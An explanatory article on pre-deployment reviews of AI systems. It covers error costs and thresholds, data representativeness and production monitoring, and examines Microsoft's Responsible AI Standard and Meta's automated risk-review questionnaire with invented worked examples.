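# Questions developers ask before deploying an AI system: error costs, production monitoring and fit of the data

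## The three questions and the terms they use

A pre-deployment review is the set of questions, tests and approvals an AI system must pass before its developer releases it. In some organisations it is a short form that the product team fills in itself, and in others it is a formal process with specialist reviewers. The contents vary, but three questions recur. What does each kind of error cost, and who bears it? How will the organisation check the system once people are using it? Do the training and test data match the developer's intended use?

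A developer can't answer any of these questions until it has stated the system's intended use, meaning the task, users, place and conditions for which it offers the system. Bad suggestions from a film recommender waste people's evenings, while the same error rate in a clinic could injure people. Similarly, a collection of photographs suits some uses and not others.

### One published list

The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, published all three questions in a playbook for product teams in March 2025. *Principles in Action* (Chong and Chatrath, 2025) introduced it as a guide for entrepreneurs, product managers, designers and others whose teams take responsible AI seriously but often lack in-house expertise.

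The Vector Institute's *Principles in Action* follows a product through five stages, from first idea to life after launch, and the three questions belong to different stages. Error costs come first. Before any model exists, teams should think through the consequences of each kind of wrong prediction, and the playbook advises against using AI where the harm from errors would outweigh a small gain in success rate. The question about data belongs to the development stage, when teams check how closely the dataset represents "your users and your use case". Further prompts cover demographics, recency, time of year, image quality and mistakes in text. A team that cannot find representative data has to consider releasing the product only to the groups its data cover, provided that this does not discriminate against a protected group. Monitoring comes last. Teams should compare live data with training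 data, decide in advance what to do when a metric falls below a set level, and make someone responsible for monitoring.

The Vector Institute's *Principles in Action Playbook* also includes worksheets for teams that want to write their answers down. The testing sheet has an open-ended question about the impact of each kind of error in the team's own case. It also mentions the option of a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases while the staff who would use it cannot see its output. All eight questions about monitoring performance on the post-deployment sheet can be answered yes or no, so a team can say that it compares live data with training data without recording which data, how often, or how large a difference would matter. Neither sheet includes the question about representative data, so a team that completed only these two would skip it.

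### The terms, in 1,000 orders

A small invented example is enough to define the vocabulary. An online shop receives 1,000 orders, and thieves using stolen cards placed 50 of them. The base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the condition sought is really present, is therefore 5%. A model gives every order a score between 0 and 1, and the shop holds back any order that scores above a chosen threshold. Suppose the results look like this:

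| | Stolen card (50) | Genuine order (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (135) | 40 correct flags | 95 false positives |
| Not flagged (865) | 10 false negatives | 855 correctly left alone |

A false positive is a case the system flagged but should not have. A false negative is a case it should have flagged but did not. Engineers call the table that counts these errors and the correct decisions a confusion matrix.

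Overall accuracy is of little use to the shop when the base rate is low. The model is right about 895 orders in 1,000, but a system that never flagged anything would be right about 950. It is more useful to know that the model catches 40 of the 50 thefts (80%) and that only 40 of its 135 flags (about 30%) are correct.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Google's lesson for developers, *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, advises against settling on the intuitive value of 0.5 when one error costs more than the other or when one class is much rarer. Suppose the shop raises its threshold, and the model now flags 30 thefts and 38 genuine orders. The shop then delays 57 fewer honest customers but misses 10 more thefts. Whether the change is worth making depends on the error cost, meaning the harm or expense that one error of a given kind causes, and who bears it. In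 money, the change pays only if a missed theft costs less than 5.7 times as much as a wrongly held order. A general rule exists for deriving thresholds from costs in this way. But different people bear the two costs. The shop loses the goods and the customer loses time, so the customer's loss counts only if someone at the shop includes it in the calculation.

A second shop, where thieves place only 10 orders in 1,000, might use the same model with the original threshold. If the model performs just as well on each kind of order, it catches 8 thefts and holds 99 genuine orders, so about 7% of its flags are correct instead of 30%. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. Representativeness is how closely the data resemble the people, inputs and conditions of the intended use.

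A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and it may stand in for what people want to know. The shop wants to know about theft, but its records probably show which charges a cardholder later disputed. Those records miss thefts that nobody noticed and include disputes from buyers who changed their minds, so a model whose table shows no errors would still make mistakes about theft.

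A release criterion is a measured level, set in advance, that a system must reach before launch. The shop might require the model to catch at least 75% of thefts while holding no more than 100 genuine orders in 1,000. Production monitoring means checking a system's inputs, outputs and effects after release, and a rollback returns users to an earlier version after a fault. The terms also apply to a chatbot's safety filter, where blocking a harmless request is a false positive and letting a harmful one through is a false negative. They fit a chatbot's free-form answers less well, because one answer can be wrong in several ways at once.

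### From a scoring rubric to question banks

*The ML Test Score*, published in 2017 by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, was an early attempt to turn such questions into a score. It sets out 28 tests for machine-learning systems in production, seven each for the data, the model, the infrastructure that trains and runs it, and the monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and circulating the documented result, and a full point for automating the test and running it repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so a team with six points for data, five for the model, five for infrastructure and one for monitoring scores one. On the rubric's scale, that indicates possible "serious holes in reliability".

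Some of the tests were effectively release criteria. For example, a team could require an error rate below 5% for users in each country and limit how much worse a new model could perform than the previous one in any country. An automated system would then approve or reject each new model before it reached users. Staff were to start new models on a small fraction of traffic and practise rollbacks when there was no emergency.

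Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found no test that more than 80% of them had in place. They considered perhaps the most important test to be a check that a model's inputs have the same values in service as in training, but it was among the least used. The interviews also revealed gaps that the teams had not noticed. One group working on speech was confident that its system could not be biased, because "we just get vectors of numbers". When the interviewers raised African American Vernacular English, the group agreed that it had work to do. Such accounts suggest that a good question can help even experts, but they come from the people who ran the programme, and there was no comparison group. None of the rubric's 28 tests dealt with the consequences of an error for the person affected.

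Other researchers were proposing standard documents at about the same time. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, the uses the developer had ruled out, the decision thresholds, and the test results for separate groups of people and for combinations such as age and sex. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed an equivalent for data, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. They worded their questions to discourage yes/no answers, so anyone who called a sample representative had to describe how they had verified it.

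Gebru's group acknowledged that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. The creator of a dataset can judge whether a sample represents the larger set it came from, but usually cannot know whether that larger set resembles a future user's customers. Whoever deploys the model has to make that comparison. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the guidance for model cards predates today's general-purpose models and has no separate section for safety evaluations, and that a datasheet describes the data but not how a model performed on them.

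By 2023 there were enough official questionnaires for researchers to start merging them. *QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2023), from Data61, the data-science arm of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, condensed 382 questions from five frameworks to 293. Four of the frameworks came from public bodies in the United States, the European Union, Canada and New South Wales, and the fifth was Microsoft's impact assessment guide, which supports the company's internal standard. The researchers sorted the questions into three levels, for executives, managers and practitioners, and tried a selection on eight research projects. The project teams found them useful for spotting risks but complained that some did not suit their project's stage.

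In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) revised the bank, adding the EU AI Act and an international standard on AI management as sources and linking each question to a development stage. The revised bank is shorter, with 245 questions. Questions on human, societal and environmental wellbeing fell from 71 to 14, while those on accountability rose from 36 to 57, of which 40 concerned management practices. The researchers attributed the increase in accountability questions to the new law and standard.

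They also warned that their own yes/no questions risk "fostering a checkbox mentality" unless respondents supply evidence. In a version for investors, they attached metrics to the questions, including the number of AI incidents that a company had reported to outsiders. This number is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a company that reports no incidents may have had none or may have no way of noticing them.

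### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a reviewer asks the shop's team whether its data match its customers. The team leader might give an opinion, such as that the customers are much like those in the training set. The team might hand over a document, such as a datasheet. It might make a measurement against a release criterion by running the model on 1,000 recent orders, splitting the results by country and comparing them with a level fixed beforehand. Or it might have a running check, such as software that compares each week's orders with the training data and alerts an engineer when they diverge.

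An opinion can be sincere but wrong, as the speech team's was. A document's claims are specific enough for someone else to dispute, but they are only as accurate as its author. A measurement has the advantage that the system can fail it, provided the team sets the required level before seeing the result. Otherwise, the team can settle for whatever it got. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) encourages organisations to set such levels in *Measure*, part of a voluntary playbook whose parent framework it is now updating. Its suggestions include defining acceptable limits for the distribution of errors and setting thresholds for how representative a dataset must be. The Vector Institute likewise tells teams to launch only once they have reached targets they chose themselves.

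A measurement describes the system on one set of data at one time, and test data are always older than the data that arrive after launch. A running check covers that later period, but only for the quantities somebody chose to track. It also has its own threshold for alerts, which Breck and colleagues advised tuning to balance false alarms against missed faults, so that the alerts stayed useful to the people receiving them. The outcome needed to judge a prediction may arrive late or never. The shop hears from annoyed customers within hours, but it may not learn of a missed theft for weeks and may never find out whether an order it cancelled was genuine.

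Demanding a running check for everything would be a mistake. The shop can count its false positives, but how much a day's delay matters to a customer is partly a judgement. The best available answer may be to write down that judgement and the reasons for it.

### Who asks, who answers and who can stop a launch

In the simplest arrangement, a product team asks itself the questions, as in the Vector playbook. Larger organisations often give the job to a central office, and buyers or regulators may ask as well. NIST recommends assessors from outside the organisation, or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. It also suggests checking that reviewers have enough independence and resources.

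The answers usually come from the people who built the system, and any one of them may not know enough. In the Australian trial, the project leads could answer all three levels of question because they were researchers, but Lee and colleagues doubted that people in commercial projects could do the same, since they may know only their own part. At Google, several teams had assumed that a larger service supplying their data or running their model would detect any problem. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* and concluded that responsible AI work has become more professional and routine, but that the people doing it often still lack the expertise and organisational support to do it well.

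A reviewer who asks these questions may be able to block a release, or may only be able to advise someone who can. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) states that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while applications built on those models go through central expert risk reviews and other launch forums. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that every organisation deploying AI should state publicly who can stop a system, rather than just recommend a delay, and which named person or body answers for a launch that went ahead despite a serious warning. Google's report identifies the body that approves its models. The paper's test also covers what would trigger a refusal, and whether the refusal would hold if competitors carried on.

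## Microsoft's release requirements, 2022 to 2026

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard sets the rules that the company's product teams follow when they build AI systems. Microsoft kept the first version, from 2019, internal but published the second, which shows where the three questions come up, who has to answer them and what follows from a bad answer. In the second version, Microsoft (2022) set 17 goals. Three refer teams to separate company policies on privacy, security and accessibility, and the other 14 have their own numbered requirements.

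Microsoft's experience with speech-to-text technology had shown why such rules might be needed. In a post announcing the standard, Microsoft (2022) cited a March 2020 academic study which found that error rates across the industry were nearly twice as high for some Black and African American communities as for white users. Microsoft had tested its own technology before release, but it concluded that the tests had not reflected how speech varies across backgrounds and regions. It consulted a sociolinguist and set out to collect more data, and the standard records the approach it took.

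To illustrate the requirements, suppose a Microsoft team plans to sell a camera system for forklifts that sounds an alarm when someone walks into the forklift's path. The product and its figures are invented.

### The impact assessment

The team begins with an impact assessment, which it completes while still defining the product (requirement A1.1). In the blank form that Microsoft (2022) released with the standard, the team describes each intended use by naming the users, their task and the place. For the alarm, the users are drivers, the task is to avoid hitting people, and the place is an indoor warehouse. The team then lists everyone the system could affect and the possible benefits and harms to each.

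Requirement RS2.1 covers error costs. The team must define predictable failures, including false positives and false negatives, and describe how they would affect each group of people. Microsoft's (2022) guide to the form uses the example of a system that blocks suspicious websites. A false positive keeps a reader away from a legitimate site and reduces the owner's traffic, although the owner never chose to use the system. A false negative exposes the reader to malicious content, which could do more harm to children. For the forklift team, a false negative could kill someone, while a false alarm makes a driver brake unnecessarily. After enough false alarms, drivers learn to ignore the alarm.

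The form has one free-text box for all of this. It includes no question about how many false alarms the team would accept to avoid one miss, although the team needs such a figure to choose a threshold.

Several requirements deal with data. A3.2 requires the team to record how well each model's inputs and output represent the concepts they stand for, and how far the training and test data limit the model's use elsewhere. Microsoft's example of a misleading label comes from a model that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital. Patients from low-income backgrounds may have left early in the past for financial reasons, so the model could predict short stays for seriously ill patients.

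Under requirements A4.1 to A4.5, the team first defines what data it needs, given the intended uses, the people affected and the places where it will sell the product. It then documents how it will collect, label and clean the data, assesses whether any existing datasets are large and suitable enough, chooses a method for evaluating them, and records the results. Suppose the forklift team has footage from a dozen warehouses in Texas but also wants to sell to cold stores in Canada, where workers wear hooded coats. Writing down what data it needs should reveal this gap in the data before anyone trains a model. In a similar case in Microsoft's guide, a system trained on data from UK hospitals needs retraining on local data before hospitals elsewhere use it.

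Reviewers named on the form must approve the assessment before development starts (A1.2). There is no system to test at that point, so they are approving predictions. The team must update and review the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage (A1.3). Only A1.2 explicitly mentions approval.

### Release criteria and tests

The team must then quantify its predictions. Under RS1.1, it documents an acceptable overall error rate for the intended uses. It also identifies the operating conditions that matter, such as lighting and camera height, and sets an acceptable range for each, along with an error rate the system must achieve within those ranges (RS1.3 and RS1.4). Some uses may call for lower rates of false positives or false negatives (RS1.5).

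The forklift team might allow 5 misses in 1,000 staged crossings and 2 false alarms per truck per shift. For hardware stores, where children may be near the trucks, it might allow only 2 misses in 1,000. RS1.2 requires the team to check that its training and test data cover the intended uses and a suitable range of conditions. Without that check, the team could meet its target by testing only in well-lit aisles.

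Microsoft has each team propose its own acceptable error rates, because a single rate would make little sense for products as different as spell-checkers and forklift alarms. A statement that a product met its release criteria is therefore uninformative without the criteria themselves, since a team that allowed 50 misses in 1,000 could say the same.

The standard also requires the team to test a near-release version to see whether the people responsible for overseeing the system can do so in realistic conditions (A5.4 to A5.6). The forklift team might check whether drivers notice that frost has covered a camera and switch to a manual procedure, with a target of 95%.

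### When a system misses its target

Suppose the alarm misses 3 crossings in 1,000 in ordinary aisles but 14 in 1,000 in cold stores, and only 88% of drivers handle the frosted camera correctly. The team has missed two targets, and Microsoft has a different rule for each.

The drivers' result falls under A5.7. The team must consult the reviewers named in the impact assessment and write a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it. If Microsoft has classed the product as a Sensitive Use, a category for high-impact systems, the team must also consult the Office of Responsible AI, the central office that runs the programme. The cold-store result falls under RS1.8. The team must try to fix the failures. If it still can't meet the criterion, it must reassess the intended uses and update its documentation.

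| Requirement | What fell short | What the standard requires |
|---|---|---|
| A5.7 | People's ability to oversee the system | Consult reviewers and document a plan for managing the gap |
| F1.6, F1.7 and F1.9 | Performance for a demographic group | Reassess the design, document any justifiable reasons for the remaining gap and inform customers |
| RS1.8 | Reliability and safety | Work on the failures, then reassess the intended uses and update the documentation |
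| RS3.4 | Stricter criteria for a particular Sensitive Use | The Office of Responsible AI reviews the results and decides how to proceed |
| RS3.6 | A target that the system used to meet | Consult reviewers, then develop and carry out a plan to close the gap |

None of these rules explicitly bars a launch. A5.7 is the weaker of the forklift team's two rules. It requires the team to consult people and write a document, but it sets no deadline for closing the gap and does not require the reviewers to accept the plan. The team could therefore launch on schedule and promise more driver training.

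RS1.8 has more force because it affects what Microsoft tells customers it is selling. The natural result would be to drop cold stores from the intended uses and, under RS1.9, list them for customers as unsupported. But RS1.8 requires a reassessment without specifying the outcome. The standard also doesn't prohibit a team from relaxing the criterion, and RS3.4 expressly provides for documenting changes to release criteria. RS3.4 is also the only rule in the table that gives the decision to someone outside the product team.

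One argument for this flexibility is that teams would have a strong reason to set easy targets if missing one automatically stopped a launch. A team that can manage a gap openly has less to lose by setting an ambitious target. But customers can't infer from a product's release that it met all its targets.

### Checks after release

The standard is more specific about monitoring, although here too the team supplies the figures. Under RS2.3, the team must document how it would roll back the whole system and how long the rollback might take to reach every place where the system runs. It must do the same for switching off a single feature and for releasing an updated model. In a data centre, a rollback may take minutes. If a forklift connects to a network only at weekends, it could run a faulty version for days. The standard sets no maximum, but a reviewer who thinks the documented time is too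 long can object before launch.

RS3.1 requires a list of monitoring methods, including ways for customers and the general public to report problems. Public reporting matters for the forklift alarm because the person who had to jump out of the way may be the only one who knows about a miss. RS3.2 requires a written procedure stating which events the team will monitor, how often it will review them and how quickly it will respond.

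Teams must also repeat many of the pre-release tests after launch, at intervals they choose (RS3.5). Microsoft's guide gives an example of what monitoring can reveal. An infrared camera used to verify people logging in to a device failed five times as often at weekends, when people logged in under different conditions with more infrared light. An average over the whole week would have partly hidden the problem.

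Customers may also find new uses for a product, such as warehouses running the alarm in their outdoor yards. The team then has to decide whether to support that use, and either evaluate the system there or tell customers that the use is unsupported (RS3.3). If evidence shows that the system is not fit for an intended use, the team has three options under RS3.7: withdraw the use and inform current customers, act to close the gap, or discontinue the system. The second option again allows the product to stay on the market while the team works to close the gap.

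### Reviews of Sensitive Uses

The forklift alarm would need an additional review because a failure could injure someone. Microsoft classes a system as a Sensitive Use if its use or misuse could seriously affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The team must report such a system to the Office of Responsible AI and follow any extra requirements that result.

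Microsoft's training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes one of these reviews. A law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee reported the request, and it went to a working group on sensitive uses, which considered each purpose separately.

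The group decided that Microsoft would not support the traffic stops. It judged that neither the technology nor the arrangements around it were mature enough to limit the harm from the system's mistakes, and Microsoft cites the risk of improper arrests. The group allowed a trial of the two prison uses, provided that people kept control of the system, the customer trained its staff, and the agency came back to Microsoft before extending it. The harm that errors could cause decided the outcome, since the same kind of technology got different answers in different settings. Microsoft says it has also at times advised teams not to proceed with a project. It chose this example itself and gives no error rates for any of the three uses.

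### A completed form

Completed impact assessments rarely become public, but one from New Zealand has. *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, by Whitman, Atkinson and Garland, uses Microsoft's template to assess a 2024 pilot of a chatbot that answers questions about government services. Callaghan Innovation, a public agency, developed the chatbot with Microsoft, and the assessment was released under the country's freedom of information law. It shows how an outside team used the template, so it is only indirect evidence about Microsoft's internal reviews.

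Whitman and colleagues wrote in the box for predictable failures that the chatbot might give incorrect or conflicting information and that people should check its answers against the sources. They did not separate false positives from false negatives, which is understandable for a chatbot. They also did not describe how a wrong answer would harm anyone, though they may have done so in the table of harms to each group, which the agency withheld from the released copy.

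Other answers are harder to explain. The team answered "No" to all three Sensitive Use triggers, one of which mentions access to social welfare benefits, yet the chatbot's landing page would offer the sample question "what benefits am I entitled to as a business owner?" Early in the form, the team wrote that members of the public might act on the chatbot's answers, and that the resulting decisions would concern users, their families and their businesses. Later, it marked the goal for systems that inform such decisions as not applicable, which removed a whole set of requirements. Its reason was that nobody should decide based on the output alone.

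The data did not quite fit the intended use either. The chatbot was for anyone in New Zealand looking for answers from government websites, but its sources would initially be mainly information for small businesses. The team noted this limit in the data section but did not narrow the intended use to match. The released copy also has an unfilled "[INSERT]" where a list of languages should be, and an empty sign-off table. It may be a draft, and the reviewers may have raised all these points later. A reviewer could find most of the problems by comparing the answers with each other, which is a reason to have the form.

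### The 2026 standard

Microsoft has since rewritten its rules. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), more than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new standard, and the company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. The 2022 version applied most of its goals to "all AI systems", while the new one has separate requirements for models, the platforms on which customers build, and finished applications.

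It also has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers technology that Microsoft builds. The new Deployer Chapter applies when Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, for its own staff or for the public. The deploying team studies the developer's documentation, evaluates the risks of its planned use, and records the risks that remain and its reasons for going ahead. This makes the team responsible for comparing the system with the setting where people will use it, which Gebru and colleagues had argued a dataset's creator usually cannot do.

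The chapters contain core requirements, which always apply, and scenario requirements, which apply only in particular cases, such as AI agents that act on a user's behalf. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a post announcing the report, explains that the company can update the scenario requirements as capabilities and risks change.

Microsoft employees answer a small set of factual questions, and an automated process uses the answers to determine which requirements their team must follow. At Meta, by contrast, a completed questionnaire can lead to an automated decision on the launch itself. Factual questions should help non-experts, because it is easier to say correctly whether a chatbot remembers earlier conversations than whether it could affect someone's life opportunities. But a wrong answer could still exempt a team from requirements it ought to meet, as the "no" did on the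 New Zealand form. Microsoft has added quality checks on the automated process but does not report how often they find a mistake.

Microsoft's report and announcement describe the new standard without reproducing its requirements, and the 2022 version appears to be the latest published in full. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the rules on missed targets have changed.

### What the review counts leave out

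From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features and more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses. Those 450 are almost a quarter of the about 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similar autonomy, and nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers.

Microsoft gives these counts but does not report how many launches reviewers refused, delayed or changed. The counts show that the process is busy, but they would be the same if reviewers had approved everything. A low number of refusals could mean that reviewers are lenient, or that they advise teams early enough that the worst ideas never reach a final review. Figures for the changes reviewers required, and for release criteria missed at launch, would help to distinguish the two.

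The report does include cases where the process seems to have affected a release. Before launching Copilot Health, a service that answers personal health questions, Microsoft researched how various groups of people would use it. It then opened the service only to selected US users aged 18 and older, to match the people in that research. The team responsible for a chatbot on Microsoft's own websites runs automated tests of whether answers are safe and supported by sources, and it halts deployment if the results fall short. This rule is firmer than anything in the 2022 table, although Microsoft does not disclose the required level.

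Monitoring has had at least one significant gap. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to open files without leaving a record in the audit log that customers rely on. A separate logging system had captured the activity, so Microsoft could search more than 90 million records. It found no evidence of harm to customers and repaired the audit log.

### The child-safety filter on MAI-Image-1

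The most informative decision about error costs in the 2026 report concerns MAI-Image-1, a model Microsoft launched in autumn 2025 that generates pictures from written descriptions. The team first tested the model without safeguards and confirmed that it could produce some harmful images. The team then added filters that screen both the user's request and the finished picture, and tested the model with its filters on an in-house set of adversarial requests and on a public benchmark.

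A final review focused on children. The team found that the model might depict them when a request only implied their presence, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". It considered the risk minor, but adjusted the filter's threshold so that the model would show children less often and be less likely to show them in a worrying situation. The filter then blocked more pictures, including some harmless ones. Microsoft judged this acceptable because the risks to child safety were greater.

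As an invented example of such a decision, suppose that 20 in every 100,000 requests would produce a worrying picture of a child. At the old setting, the filter stops 15 of them and also blocks 100 harmless pictures. At the new setting, it stops 19 and blocks 500 harmless ones. The change prevents four more worrying pictures but wrongly blocks 400 more harmless ones, or 100 for each worrying picture prevented. It is worthwhile if one worrying picture is more than 100 times as bad as one wrongful refusal. Many people would readily accept that trade, and might accept a much higher ratio.

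The people affected by the false positives include parents and teachers who want ordinary pictures of children and have to reword their requests or give up. Microsoft explains which error it chose to reduce and why, which is more than the single box on the 2022 form would require. But it does not publish the threshold or either error rate before and after the change, so nobody outside the company can work out the ratio it accepted between the two errors.

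Microsoft kept the same basic safeguards for the next model, MAI-Image-2, and reviewed more than 2,000 of its pictures by hand. It found very few that were potentially harmful, and those were ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. A sample of this size can miss rare faults. Even if reviewers find no example of a fault in 2,000 randomly chosen pictures, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 in 1,000. The reviewed pictures came from private benchmarking, so they may differ from those the public requests. Microsoft continues to monitor requests and pictures that its filters flag, but flagged cases are a poor guide to what the filters miss.

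## Meta's questionnaire and its automated decisions

In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began giving many teams an automated decision on the project itself, whereas Microsoft's automated process only selects a team's requirements. Meta's product reviews began with a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over the company's handling of users' personal information. They came to cover privacy, harm to minors and the spread of misleading or toxic content, and employees carried out nearly all of them until 2025.

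### From questionnaire to launch

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes the new process, drawing on internal documents that the US broadcaster NPR obtained. Previously, a team could not release an update until risk assessors approved it. Now the team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that identifies risk areas and sets requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, but only by exception. The product team decides whether to request a human review, for example because the project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback.

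According to the documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. It was considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", a category that includes violent content and falsehoods. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union were to stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. NPR did not reproduce the questionnaire, so it is unclear whether teams have to describe error costs, monitoring or the fit of their data.

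### Meta's reply

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. In an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision but denied that AI was making risk decisions. According to him, people write down in advance the parts of a decision that need no discussion, such as rules for deleting data, and the system applies them. It sends staff any issue it flags and anything the rules do not cover. The first areas were privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security.

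The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A change can be low-risk even in a sensitive area, such as a new button colour in teenagers' privacy settings. Software can also apply a written rule about data deletion more reliably than a busy employee. But Meta still has to sort the low-risk projects from the rest, relying largely on what the team wrote in the questionnaire.

The review system is therefore a classifier, and the questions developers ask about other systems apply to it too. A false positive sends a harmless project to a reviewer or adds unnecessary requirements, which wastes the team's time. A false negative lets a risky project through with too few requirements, and any harm falls mainly on users. An obvious release criterion would be a limit on the share of risky projects the system may miss. Neither Sherman nor Meta, in its statement to NPR, gave such a limit.

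### What Meta has measured

In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". People would still review high or novel risks and would audit automated reviews of low-risk updates afterwards.

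Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* publicly described the programme in March 2026. By then AI was also doing some of the work that comes before a decision. It could pre-fill documents, find the requirements that applied to a product, and scan proposals and code for problems. Protti writes that in most cases AI does a first pass, while experts check for accuracy and concentrate on the hardest cases. Protti does not say whether the experts check every case or a sample, or whether product teams still certify their own fixes.

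The account's only figure about the reviews is that Meta conducts "tens of thousands" a year. The other claims may be true, but Protti gives no measurements to support them.

| Claim in the March 2026 account | Figure given | A measurement that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta identifies risks earlier | None | The stage at which staff found each risk, before and after the change |
| Meta applies safeguards more consistently | None | How often similar projects receive the same requirements |
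| Outcomes are "dramatically better" | None | Serious problems found after launch, per 1,000 projects |

Meta has published better evidence about a different automated review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) evaluates a system that checks changes to the company's software and approves those it rates as low-risk. The system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use. Engineers later reversed the changes it had reviewed at a third the rate of other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common. The comparison favors the system, since it was meant to handle the safer changes. Still, the paper reports how often things went wrong, and also that raising the cut-off from the 25th to the 50th percentile of predicted risk increased the approval rate to about 60%.

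Comparable figures for Risk Review would be harder to collect, because a privacy problem can go unnoticed for months, whereas a bad software change may crash something within hours. But Meta could at least count the products it had to withdraw or alter after launch, with separate totals for automated and human decisions.

### When one team does everything

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive, speaking anonymously, expected that launching products faster, with less scrutiny and opposition, would create more risk.

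These predictions come from people who knew the old process, and they gave no error rates for it either. But it is possible to work out which mistakes the new arrangement would tend to let through.

Suppose a team builds a feature that suggests local group chats. The questionnaire asks whether the feature uses people's location, and the team mistakenly answers no because it never requests GPS data. But the feature relies on another team's service, which estimates location from internet connections. The system applies its rules correctly to the wrong answer and leaves out a requirement to hide teenagers from strangers nearby. The team then truthfully certifies that it has met every requirement on its list. This final check can't catch the mistake because the team still has the same misunderstanding. A reviewer from another department might have asked how the feature identifies local groups.

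Accepting the verdict also introduces a bias. A team has reason to complain when the system demands something unnecessary, because the demand delays its launch, but not when the system omits something important, which the team may not even notice. Meta will therefore hear about far more false positives than false negatives, and if it adjusts its rules in response to complaints, the rules will gradually become more lenient.

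People may also overrate their own fixes. In *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people who build AI products, none of them privacy experts, to identify three privacy risks in a product concept and plan how to reduce them. The participants considered their plans effective against 56 of the 72 risks, or 78%. Independent privacy experts, asked whether the plans dealt with the risks, gave an average score of 3.86 out of 6, where 4 meant "slightly agree". The two groups used different scales, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The participants had no launch at stake, so pressure to release a product probably doesn't explain any overrating.

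Meta's audits are supposed to catch such errors, and how well they work depends on their size and method. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 projects carry a serious risk, and wrong answers hide 10 of them. The system clears those 10 along with 950 harmless projects. If auditors check a random 5% of the cleared projects, or 48, there is about a 60% chance that they will pick none of the 10. Even if they pick one, auditors who only reread the questionnaire will find the same wrong answer that the system used. They would need to examine the product itself and check more of the projects where a missed risk would do the most harm.

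A later FTC settlement, from 2019, requires independent audits every other year until 2039, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. The article also reports that the October 2025 cuts seemed to affect the teams responsible for complying with the settlement. Audits two years apart may find weaknesses in the programme, but they would come too late for many individual launches.

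Software can enforce some requirements regardless of what a team wrote on its form. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes privacy controls that Meta applies at the point where its systems access data. These controls can make a product follow a rule about data, but they can't help judge whether a feature that uses data as permitted would also make it easier for strangers to approach teenagers.

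### The objection to AI reviewers

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, opposes any use of AI for this work. Writing for EPIC in *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI reproduces patterns, so a model trained on Meta's past reviews would approve whatever resembled the products Meta had approved before. They also argue that it could not recognise a new kind of risk or understand a product's social setting.

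Sherman would presumably answer that people write the rules. But Sherman also told the IAPP that staff had developed the rules by looking at the decisions they were already making. If those decisions were too lenient, the rules could be too, even without a trained model.

One of EPIC's examples complicates its case for restoring human reviewers. An internal Meta policy allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had all approved it. Human approval did not prevent that failure, so restoring human reviewers might not prevent similar ones. The example better supports EPIC's other proposal, that regulators should require risk assessments and companies should publish them so that outsiders can challenge them.

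### Assessments that language models help to write

EPIC's claim that AI cannot identify new risks is too strong, at least when people work with it. In the *Privy* study, Lee, Yang and colleagues randomly gave half the participants a written template and the other half a tool that used the language model GPT-4.1 to suggest risks and prompt them to think about fixes. Thirteen privacy experts rated the assessments without knowing which group wrote them. They scored the AI-assisted group's risks as more relevant (5.09 against 4.06 out of 6) and its plans as more practical (4.42 against 3.42).

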